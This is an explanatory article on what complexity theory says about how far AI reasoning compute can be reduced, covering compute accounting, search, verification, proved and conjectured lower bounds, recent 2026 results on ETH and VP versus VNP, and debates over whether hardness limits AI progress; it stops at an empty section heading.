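# What complexity theory says about how far reasoning compute can be compressed

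## What is reasoning compute, and what would it mean to compress it?

Reasoning compute is the number of arithmetic operations an AI system performs while working on a problem, after training. Engineers also call it inference compute or test-time compute. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a hard problem, a model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before answering. Its operators can use more compute on the same problem by letting the chain run longer, or by having the model try many times and keeping one of the results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls such methods test-time scaling and distinguishes them from training-time scaling, which enlarges the model or its training data.

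Models can use large amounts of reasoning compute. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed models up to 131,072 tokens for a single answer to a competition problem in mathematics or programming, and up to four times that when a model could make several attempts or revise its work. The question is by how many factors of ten this compute could still fall with better algorithms before reaching a limit, and what would change if the answer were many.

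### Counting the operations

Reasoning compute is a product of three factors:

reasoning compute = attempts × tokens per attempt × operations per token

The third factor depends on the size of the model. A model contains many numbers called parameters, and producing one token takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for every parameter in use. Many models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, uses 37 billion out of 671 billion. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* applies the two-operation rule to a model with 100 billion active parameters. Each token then takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, and a chat reply of 500 tokens takes about 10¹⁴.

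Suppose the same model makes 100 attempts at a hard problem and writes 20,000 tokens each time. That takes 100 × 20,000 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, as many as 4,000 chat replies take. An Nvidia H100 chip running at a tenth of its peak speed, Epoch AI's rough figure for this kind of work, would need a little over an hour.

The formula is approximate because it leaves out the operations needed to read the prompt and to compare each new token with the text before it, a step called attention. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) shows that the compute used for attention in a long output grows with the square of its length, so doubling a very long chain of thought more than doubles its total compute. At ordinary lengths, the formula is accurate enough. Energy use, at least, rises nearly in proportion to token count. *Energy Use of AI Inference* estimates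 that 15 times more tokens per query raises the median energy 13-fold.

The compression factor is the old reasoning compute divided by the new, for the same problems solved at the same success rate. If a better system needs 10 attempts of 5,000 tokens, on a model half the size, it performs 10 × 5,000 × 10¹¹ = 5 × 10¹⁵ operations. The compression factor is 80, the product of a factor of ten from fewer attempts, four from shorter attempts and two from the smaller model. Headroom is the largest compression factor still possible. Suppose, for illustration, that no system could solve these problems with fewer than 4 × 10¹³ operations, the number needed for one 200-token attempt on the original model. The original system's headroom would then be 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the improved system would have used up 1.9 of them. A faster chip would not change any of these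 figures, because it performs the same operations in less time.

The count has to include all three factors. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but each token cost more, so the dollar cost fell only about threefold. Price is a poor proxy for operations, and the true compression factor can't be calculated without parameter counts, which OpenAI does not publish.

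### Search as a tree

Solving many hard problems means choosing a sequence of steps. If each step offers b options (the branching factor) and a solution takes d steps, the possible sequences form a tree with b^d paths. Ten options and six steps give a million paths. The table compares two ways to reduce the compute needed for an exhaustive search of that tree. One cuts the compute for examining each path by a factor of ten, and the other rules out some of the options at each step.

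| Change to the search | Compression factor at 6 steps | Compression factor at 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Each path costs a tenth as much | 10 | 10 |
| 5 options per step instead of 10 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 3 options per step instead of 10 | about 1,370 | about 1.9 million |

The constant saving is a factor of ten at any tree depth, but the saving from a smaller b multiplies at every step, so it is largest on the problems that originally needed the most compute.

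Game-playing programs show the difference. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over a hundred million positions a second. Go offers around 250 legal moves a turn and chess about 35, yet DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go at a superhuman level in 2016 while examining orders of magnitude fewer positions, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues recount. One of AlphaGo's neural networks proposed promising moves, which reduced b in practice. Another scored positions, so the program did not have to play every line out to the end of the game.

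A language model that makes repeated attempts samples paths from such a tree. Suppose a solution needs six correct steps in a row, and the model gets each one right half the time. A single attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 79 percent for 100 attempts in this example. If the model instead gets each step right 80 percent of the time, five attempts give a 78 percent chance. This compresses the compute by a factor of about 20 without changing the length of the attempts or the size of the model.

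### Finding an answer and checking it

A successful attempt is of little use unless something can distinguish it from the failures. For some problems this is easy. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis factored RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number, by finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (years of running time on one graphics chip), according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, and anyone can check them with one multiplication. The schoolbook method requires about 18,000 products of single digits, which a laptop computes in a tiny fraction of a second.

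The gap between searching and checking exists because a search has to deal with all the candidates, while a check deals with only one. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* gives the example of a sudoku, which is slow to fill in and quick to check. But not every problem has this gap. We can check that a route between two cities is under 500 kilometres by adding up the lengths of its parts. To check that it is the shortest route, we have to rule out all the others, and the claim comes with no similar evidence that would let us do so.

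A verifier is a procedure that checks answers or parts of answers, and its quality can matter as much as the quality of the attempts. Yang and colleagues saved three candidate programs for each programming task and compared ways of choosing among them. Asking the model to read the candidates and choose one produced correct submissions in 376 of 500 cases. Running the same candidates on the example inputs supplied with each task, and keeping the one that passed the most examples, produced 453. Most of the difference arose because the judging model often returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions. The judging model also used more compute than running the examples, since its tokens count as reasoning compute.

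### Upper bounds and lower bounds

An algorithm that solves a problem gives an upper bound on the resources the problem requires. For example, an algorithm can find out whether a name is on an unsorted list of a million entries by reading every entry, so a million reads are enough. A lower bound is an amount of some resource that every algorithm in a stated class has been proved to need. Here the lower bound is also a million reads, because an algorithm that skips an entry can't rule out that the name is there. Since the two bounds are equal, there is no room to reduce the number of reads.

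A lower bound applies only to algorithms in the stated class. The proof about the list covers algorithms that have no information about the order of the entries. If the list is already sorted, 20 readings are enough, since each one halves the part that remains. The sorted list is a different problem, so this does not refute the lower bound. Much of the uncertainty about headroom arises because a real problem may have structure that a proof leaves out.

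Computer scientists usually state bounds as asymptotic growth, meaning how fast the required computation grows with the size of the input, ignoring constant factors. For an input of size n = 100, an algorithm that takes 1,000 × n operations needs 100,000, while one that takes n² needs only 10,000. When n is a million, the first algorithm needs a thousand times fewer operations than the second. Factoring is a practical example. Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips, which improved the constant factor. RSA keys in ordinary use have at least 2,048 bits, and *New RSA number factored* estimates that breaking one would take about 10¹⁰ times as much effort as RSA-260, an 862-bit number that Eric Lu had factored earlier the same month. A tenfold gain in software makes little difference against such growth, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored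 With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers 2,048-bit keys still out of reach for non-quantum computers. However, the 10¹⁰ estimate assumes the best published methods, and nobody has published a proof that factoring must take that much computation.

The compute a task needs also depends on the input. Worst-case compute is the most an algorithm uses on any input of a given size, and average-case compute is the mean over inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Quicksort, a common sorting method, makes about 11,000 comparisons on average to sort 1,000 items in random order, but its simplest version makes about 500,000 if the items are already in order. So even when a lower bound shows that the worst case needs a lot of compute, most inputs may need little.

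Some lower bounds are proved outright, while others, called conditional lower bounds, depend on an unproved assumption. The bound of a million readings for the unsorted list is proved. The sudoku bound is conditional. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can fill in every solvable sudoku, on grids of any size, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

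Upper bounds can be conditional too, and a proof that removes the conditions can be mistaken for a faster algorithm. In November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) identified six AI-generated papers from Google Research as a likely source. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, explained there that the papers prove the running time of the number field sieve, an existing factoring method, without the unproved assumptions that earlier analyses needed; they did not make the sieve faster.

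### Training compute and reasoning compute

Developers use training compute to set a model's parameters before anyone uses the model. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text, compared with two for each token when the model is in use. Training takes more because it adds a backward pass, which needs about twice as many operations as the forward pass. A model with 10¹¹ parameters and 10¹³ training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, as many as reasoning through 15 million problems at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations each. The developer trains the model once for all users, but every new problem requires its own reasoning compute.

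Reducing one can increase the other. With a fixed number of operations per question, a smaller model can make more attempts, but each attempt is weaker unless the developer trains the model for longer. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted this trade-off to 106 models in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. When they counted the compute used by repeated attempts, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the customary 20 tokens per parameter. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters and answered fairly simple questions, so the forecast for large models is an extrapolation.

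Data from larger models show the same pattern. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 reasoning tokens to score 70 percent, while models trained with about a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many tokens. (The post describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its own token counts give 1.2.) The increase in inference operations is probably smaller, since models trained with less compute tend to have fewer parameters and so use fewer operations per token. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, the trade-off also has a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that range, more of one kind of compute hardly makes up for less of the other.

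Whether compressing reasoning saves compute overall therefore depends on how developers achieved the compression and how often people use the result. Suppose the eighty-fold compression in the earlier example came entirely from raising training compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations. The new system saves just under 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per problem, so it recovers the extra training compute after about 23 million problems. A better search procedure that needed no extra training would save compute from the first problem. Published rates of algorithmic progress mostly do not measure either saving. Epoch AI, for example, defines software progress in AI by the training compute needed to reach a given capability, and treats inference progress separately.

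## Which lower bounds on search have been proved?

Computer scientists have proved lower bounds for searches that treat a problem as a black box and for several restricted kinds of algorithm. For unrestricted algorithms on problems of practical interest, they mostly have conjectures, and AI models refuted two of the best-known conjectures in October 2026.

### Black-box search

Suppose that exactly one of N candidates solves a problem, and that an algorithm can learn about a candidate only by submitting it to a checker that returns yes or no. If the solution is equally likely to be any of the N, it is equally likely to come first, second or last in whatever order the algorithm tries them. The expected number of checks is therefore

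(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2

For a million candidates that is about 500,000 checks, half the worst case for the unsorted list described earlier. No order beats another, because each "no" rules out one candidate and gives no information about the rest. Choosing the order at random doesn't help either. (An algorithm that knows a solution exists can skip the check when one candidate remains, but this saves only 1/N of a check on average.)

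With repeated sampling, a language model whose attempts each succeed with probability 1/N needs N attempts on average, because independent attempts can repeat old failures. Remembering every failure would reduce the number of attempts by less than a factor of two. A larger reduction requires either knowledge of which candidates are likely to work or a checker that returns more than yes or no.

The bound holds for every non-quantum algorithm, including neural networks, whose only information is the checker's answers. It doesn't apply to an algorithm that can read the problem itself. For example, someone solving a sudoku who sees two 7s in the same row can discard every grid with 7s in those two cells, not just the grid they are looking at.

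The limit is weaker for quantum computers, because a quantum algorithm can submit a combination of all N candidates to the checker at once. Each candidate has a number called its amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size at the end is the chance of reading out that candidate. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved in 1997 that any quantum algorithm still needs on the order of √N checks. Roughly speaking, one check can raise the solution's amplitude by only about 2/√N, so bringing it close to 1 takes a number of checks proportional to √N.

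Grover's search algorithm, published in 1996, matches this limit with about 0.79 × √N checks. For a trillion candidates, it needs about 785,000 checks, while a classical search needs 500 billion on average. But a problem with n yes-or-no choices has 2^n candidates, so Grover's algorithm still needs about 2^(n/2) checks, a number that doubles with every two choices added.

### The time hierarchy theorem

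The black-box bound assumes that the algorithm can't see the problem's structure. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, doesn't need this assumption. It shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time, so some problems have no fast algorithm.

The proof constructs such a problem. The input is the text of a program, n characters long, and the question is whether that program, run on its own text, fails to answer "yes" within 2^n steps. If a program Q could always solve this problem within 2^n steps, we could run Q on its own text. If Q answers "yes", it did answer "yes" in time, so the right answer was "no". If Q answers "no", it failed to answer "yes", so the right answer was "yes". Q is wrong either way, so no such program exists. Mathematicians call this kind of argument diagonalization. A slightly slower program does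 solve the problem, in about n × 2^n steps, by simulating the given program for 2^n steps and checking whether it answers "yes".

The theorem covers every classical algorithm, known or unknown, and the same construction works for almost any other running time. For the problem above, a classical algorithm can be faster than the simulation method by no more than a factor of about n.

Few people need to know what a program does when run on its own text, but researchers have extended the bound to some more natural problems by showing that they are at least as hard. One such problem is deciding who wins from a given chess position on boards of any size. Nobody has done this for scheduling, route planning or any other problem whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly.

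### Limits of standard satisfiability solvers

For one family of checkable problems, researchers have instead proved limits on particular methods. A satisfiability problem is a list of conditions, called clauses, on true-or-false variables. Each clause has a form like "x or y or not z", and the whole list is called a formula. The task is to find an assignment that makes every clause true, or to show that none exists. Standard solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. The solver guesses values until it reaches a contradiction, works out which guesses caused it, and adds a new clause that rules out that combination.

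Each new clause follows from earlier ones by a rule called resolution, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". So when a solver reports that no assignment satisfies a formula, the record of its run is a resolution proof about as long as the run itself. If the formula's shortest resolution proof is enormous, the solver's running time must be too.

Armin Haken found such formulas in 1985. They express the claim that n + 1 pigeons can sit in n holes with no two sharing a hole. Each pairing of a pigeon with a hole has one variable, so 51 pigeons and 50 holes give 2,550 variables. Haken proved that the shortest resolution refutation of this claim grows exponentially with n.

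His result needs no unproved assumption and holds no matter how well the solver guesses. Even a neural network that picked the ideal variable at every step would need to produce an exponentially long proof.

Cutting planes, a proof system that works with inequalities between whole numbers, can prove the pigeonhole fact in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n. Let each variable be 1 if its pigeon sits in its hole and 0 otherwise. The variables must add up to at least n + 1 because every pigeon needs a hole, but to at most n because every hole takes at most one pigeon, which is a contradiction. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that resolution also has short proofs of the pigeonhole fact if it may introduce new variables as abbreviations for combinations of old ones. In both cases a richer language for the intermediate steps compresses the proof by an exponential factor, which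 better guessing could not have done.

Pavel Pudlák proved in 1997 that cutting planes has hard formulas of its own. Proving that every proof system has hard formulas would also prove P ≠ NP.

### The permanent

In November 2026, AI models proved a lower bound for a broader class of algorithms, those that compute with additions and multiplications. The bound concerns the permanent, a property of matrices (rectangular tables of numbers).

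The determinant of a square matrix is a sum of products, each containing one entry from every row and every column, and half of the products have a minus sign. The permanent is the same sum with every sign positive. If a 2 × 2 matrix has a and b in its top row and c and d below, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. A 10 × 10 matrix has about 3.6 million such products. Gaussian elimination computes the determinant without listing them, using about n³ operations on an n × n matrix. Nobody has found a comparably fast method for the permanent, and the best known method takes about 2^n operations.

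Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no such shortcut exists. He considered algebraic circuits, which start from variables and constants, add and multiply them, and can reuse any intermediate result. The class VP contains the polynomials, such as the determinant, that have circuits of polynomial size, where the number of operations grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The class VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials, and the permanent is among the hardest of these. Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, therefore means that the permanent has no circuits of polynomial size.

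On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP found by its AI, and OpenAI released another later that day. Both companies also supplied versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares the results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs circuits of size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), and OpenAI's gives 2^Ω((log n)^(5/4)), where Ω means "at least some constant times". The bounds hold in every number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, where plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

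Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power of n, but they do so very slowly. If logarithms are base 2 and the unknown constant is set to 1 for illustration, Anthropic's bound for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix is about 3 million operations. OpenAI's is about 225,000, which is less than the number of entries in the matrix (over a million). The best known method takes around 2^1024 operations, or about 10^308. The true requirement could lie anywhere between the bounds and that figure, so with these numbers the proofs do not rule out a compression of about 300 orders of magnitude.

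OpenAI released a lower bound for matrix multiplication the next day. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n^2.25, which matches an algorithm OpenAI had published in October. More precisely, any arithmetic circuit for the task needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions, according to Bill Gasarch's blog post *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

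Running a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, so this bound is relevant to the number of operations needed per token. For two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the schoolbook method uses 10¹² multiplications and the bound is 5 × 10⁸, so no arithmetic circuit can reduce the number of multiplications by more than a factor of 2,000. But the bound covers only exact products of arbitrary matrices, so a smaller network or an approximate calculation could save more. Gasarch adds that there is no such bound for Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits.

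### P versus NP in December 2026

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class it can solve in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A computer can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs. But three billion users form more than 10^2,228 possible groups, and nobody knows a general method that is significantly faster than trying them all.

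This problem, called Clique, is NP-complete, as are satisfiability and tens of thousands of others. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A proof that P ≠ NP would cover every classical algorithm, but it would not necessarily give a large lower bound. P ≠ NP would still allow an algorithm that solves satisfiability in n^(log n) steps. For 1,000 variables that is about 10^30 steps, compared with 10^301 for trying every assignment.

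Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs don't settle the matter, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary programs. A program can inspect the digits of a number and decide what to do next, while an algebraic circuit can only add and multiply. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) illustrates the difference with two similar-looking tasks. Deciding whether a simple two-layer logic circuit ever outputs "true" is NP-complete. Deciding whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero is easy, because a circuit that does will almost certainly give a nonzero output on random numbers. Fortnow also explains that VP ≠ VNP does not even imply its closest counterpart for logic circuits, which is itself a weaker statement than NP having no polynomial-size circuits.

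Fortnow and Aaronson agree that P ≠ NP is probably true (Aaronson put his confidence at 96 percent), but they disagree about how near a proof is. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". The matrix multiplication bound moved him most, because he had never expected any bound of that kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP itself. He was also encouraged that both VP ≠ VNP proofs end in a diagonalization, which he expects to get around the "natural proofs" barrier. That barrier rules out a wide range of other approaches if standard cryptography is secure.

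Fortnow expects no proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime, "by man or machine". He argues that such a proof must show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and nobody has a good approach to that. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), he also pointed out that OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematical manuscripts solved hundreds of open problems but covered fewer than a tenth of the problems its AI had attempted.

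Recent experience gives some reason to doubt long timelines. Fortnow admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he did not foresee AI finding proofs within five years, and Gasarch had not considered that someone might prove the matrix multiplication exponent optimal. But Fortnow's technical objection still holds, because Aaronson offers no route from algebraic circuits to general programs and bases his forecast mainly on the pace of recent results.

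### The exponential time hypotheses

P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial-time algorithms for NP-complete problems, so researchers often assumed something stronger. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with three variables in each clause, takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. If c were 0.1, a formula with 1,000 variables could require 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, and every ten extra variables would double that number.

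The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) covers formulas with longer clauses. Trying every assignment to n variables takes about 2^n steps. If SETH is true, no algorithm can cut that exponent by a fixed percentage for all clause lengths. For example, an algorithm might take 2^(0.9n) steps on clauses of three variables, but at some greater length every algorithm would need more steps than that.

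Both hypotheses are false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own the next day. Fortnow describes OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For any fixed clause length, the algorithm decides whether a formula has a solution, and counts the solutions, in about 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps, where O means "at most some constant times". The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts ETH. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude research model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input.

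The improvement is tiny at any realistic size. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, the exponent for a million variables would be 0.97 million instead of a million. The actual algorithm does not achieve even that. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a size no computer could store.

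The refutation matters more for the many conditional lower bounds that assumed these hypotheses. For example, ETH implied that Clique takes exponential time in the number of people in the network. That may still be true, as Computational Complexity emphasises, but the argument from ETH no longer holds.

The new algorithm also doesn't speed up every NP-complete problem. Using it on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, requires translating the problem into a formula with many more variables than there are cities. If 100 cities became 10,000 variables, for example, even an algorithm that cut the exponent to a tenth of the number of variables would take 2^1,000 steps, while the best direct method takes about 2^100. Speeding up all of NP this way would require a far larger improvement on 3-SAT.

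Two conjectures about easier problems were disproved in the same month. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Researchers had long believed that no algorithm could improve the exponents of the standard methods, which take n² and n³ steps. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reports algorithms from Anthropic that take n^1.9992 steps and, for networks with whole-number distances, n^2.9995. Ignoring constant factors, the 3SUM algorithm saves about 1 percent of the steps on a list of a million numbers, and a tenfold saving would require a list of 10^1,250 numbers.

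Fortnow warned in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in SETH, although he thought it unlikely to be disproved soon. He named the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions, as another such assumption. OpenAI's October manuscripts included a proof of that conjecture. Expert belief in a hardness assumption is therefore evidence, but weaker than a proof, and the precise exponent is especially doubtful.

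Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with a weaker conjecture: for some constant c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. If c were 0.5, a formula with 1,000 variables might be solvable in a little over 3 billion steps, compared with 10^30 under ETH with c = 0.1.

### Levin's universal search

For problems with a fast verifier, Leonid Levin described a search algorithm in 1973 whose growth rate no other algorithm can beat. It runs every possible program at once, giving each L-bit program about 1/2^L of the total running time. It passes every candidate solution the programs produce to the verifier and stops when the verifier accepts one.

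Suppose the best program for some problem is L bits long and takes T steps to find and check a solution. Levin's search finds one in about 2^L × T steps. The factor 2^L does not depend on the size of the input, so the search is asymptotically as fast as the best program, even if nobody knows that program. If P = NP, Levin's search already finds solutions to all solvable satisfiability problems in polynomial time.

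The constant makes it useless in practice. For a program of 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters of text, the factor is 2^1,000, or about 10^301. Someone who discovered the program and ran it directly could save up to that factor on every input without improving the asymptotic growth rate.

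## Do the lower bounds bind on real problems?

Critics of forecasts of rapid AI progress sometimes argue that hardness results limit what any intelligence can do, or how fast AI systems could improve themselves. Others reply that these results apply only to exact, fully general solutions on the worst inputs. Both are partly right, because most textbook algorithms are already close to their known limits, but solvers for some very hard problems have become much faster while the worst-case bounds stayed the same.

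### The argument that hardness limits AI

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, apply the time hierarchy theorem to language models. A model does a fixed amount of arithmetic on a prompt of a given length, whatever the prompt asks. The small model they tested performed about 109 billion operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, or about two per token for each of its 3.2 billion parameters. For a long prompt of N tokens, most of the operations are in the attention step, and the total grows as N² × d, where d is the number of values representing each token. They conclude that a model will unavoidably give wrong answers if the prompt contains a task of size n, smaller than N, that takes n³ steps or more. They add that a second model could not reliably check the answer, because checking can take as long as solving.

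The argument is partly sound, because no system can finish a task in fewer steps than the task requires. But N² × d is roughly the number of operations needed to process the prompt once, and a model that writes a chain of thought does more arithmetic with every token it writes. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 100,000 tokens performs about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, even if the prompt is one line long. Sikka and Sikka reply that the operation behind each token stays the same, and that token budgets are too small for many complex tasks. They offer this as intuition and leave the analysis to later work. If the arithmetic per token is fixed, the token budget limits the total, and how large that budget must be depends on the task.

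In their examples, they also confuse the number of steps one method takes with the number the task requires. They cite matrix multiplication as a task that takes n³ steps, but Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969. The prompt also has to contain the matrices. Two 100 × 100 matrices have 20,000 entries, so N is at least 20,000 and N² is at least 400 million, while the schoolbook method needs only a million multiplications.

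Another example is checking that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest, which they say requires comparing it with about 10¹⁷ other routes. They reach this figure by ruling out shortcuts. Dynamic programming, a standard method that stores the best way to visit each subset of the cities, takes about 400 million steps (20² × 2²⁰). A laptop can do that in seconds, and a language model with access to a computer can write the program.

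Other critics use computational hardness to argue against an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern Branwen quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only √2 (about 1.41) times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70 percent of the AI's own level, so the process would die out. Branwen objects that the AI could match its own level by copying itself. More fundamentally, the square is an assumption. Nobody has defined "designing a mind" precisely enough to prove a lower bound for it.

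In a more concrete version of the argument, improvements to hardware and software might soon bring diminishing returns because circuit design and memory management involve variants of graph colouring and the travelling salesman problem, which are NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). Returns might soon diminish, but NP-hardness would not be the reason, because it is compatible with both small and large remaining gains. If current methods already produce circuit layouts within 1 percent of the best possible, no intelligence can gain more than 1 percent from better layouts. If the layouts are twice as long as they need to be, a better rule of thumb could gain a lot without finding the optimum.

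### The reply

According to Branwen, the critics assume that most tasks that matter belong to hard complexity classes and that agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes. They also assume that the best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, for slightly larger rewards, and that those rewards will not add up to much. Branwen considers each of these premises doubtful or false.

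The evidence against the claim about small sizes is strong. Researchers have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 percent of the optimum. Branwen also cites a satisfiability solver that planned for a set of satellites by solving a formula with 19.89 million variables and 70 million clauses. The number of possible assignments has about six million digits, but the solver finished in 14.5 seconds and never had to undo a guess, so its effective branching factor was 1.

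Branwen's point about constant factors is weaker. Careful programming and specialised chips can save several orders of magnitude of compute, which Branwen says would let an AI solve considerably larger problems, but how much larger depends on how fast the algorithm's running time grows. With a thousand times as much compute, an algorithm that takes n² steps can handle inputs about 32 times as large, but one that takes 2^n steps can handle only ten more variables. When running time grows exponentially, the critics are right that the best agent will be only slightly ahead in problem size. On problems of the same size, though, a thousandfold saving is still a thousandfold compression, whatever the growth rate.

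Branwen notes that shipping companies earn profits of only a few percent of revenue, so a company that removed the last 1 or 2 percent of waste from its routes would have a major advantage.

The blog post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human ability. It argues that a particular instance of a hard problem may have some regularity to exploit, or that an agent may find a way to avoid the problem. This is hard to dispute for a single instance, because a program that prints the right answer is fast. No theorem about growth rates can therefore set a minimum compute for one particular mathematics problem.

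But the claim is too strong. In the comments, the author expects that some cryptographic algorithms would be secure even against a superintelligence, which is a practical limit. Haken's result about pigeonhole formulas also matters in practice, because standard solvers without special techniques get stuck on such formulas with a few hundred variables, although they can solve planning problems with millions.

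### How much textbook algorithms have improved

Examples like these can support either side, so a broad sample is more useful. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces the history of 113 algorithm families using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family contains all the algorithms that exactly solve one problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. The paper counts an algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grows more slowly than its predecessors'.

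Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, usually because someone replaced an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one. For the rest, the improvement depended on the problem size. The last column of the table converts the median rate into the time needed for a tenfold improvement.

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year | Years for a tenfold gain at that rate |
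|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 40 |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 16 |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 9 |

The gains came more suddenly than the averages suggest. The maximum subarray problem is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The obvious method adds up the numbers between every possible start and end, which takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 and soon reduced this to n². In 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that reads the list once, keeping a running total that resets to zero whenever it becomes negative and remembering the highest total so far. For a list of a million numbers, the count fell from 10¹⁸ steps to 10⁶ in five years. The growth rate can't improve further, because any correct algorithm has to read the whole list.

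Ignoring constant factors could have distorted these results, but Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the actual step counts for 65 percent of the families and found almost no systematic difference. A more serious limitation is how they treat problems that stay exponential. If a new algorithm takes 2^n steps and the old one took 2^(2n), they record no improvement, because both are impractical at the sizes they consider. At n = 30, though, the new algorithm needs about a billion steps and the old one about a billion billion.

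Progress has also slowed. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 percent of the families known at the time. By the 2010s the figure was 7 percent.

### How many are already optimal

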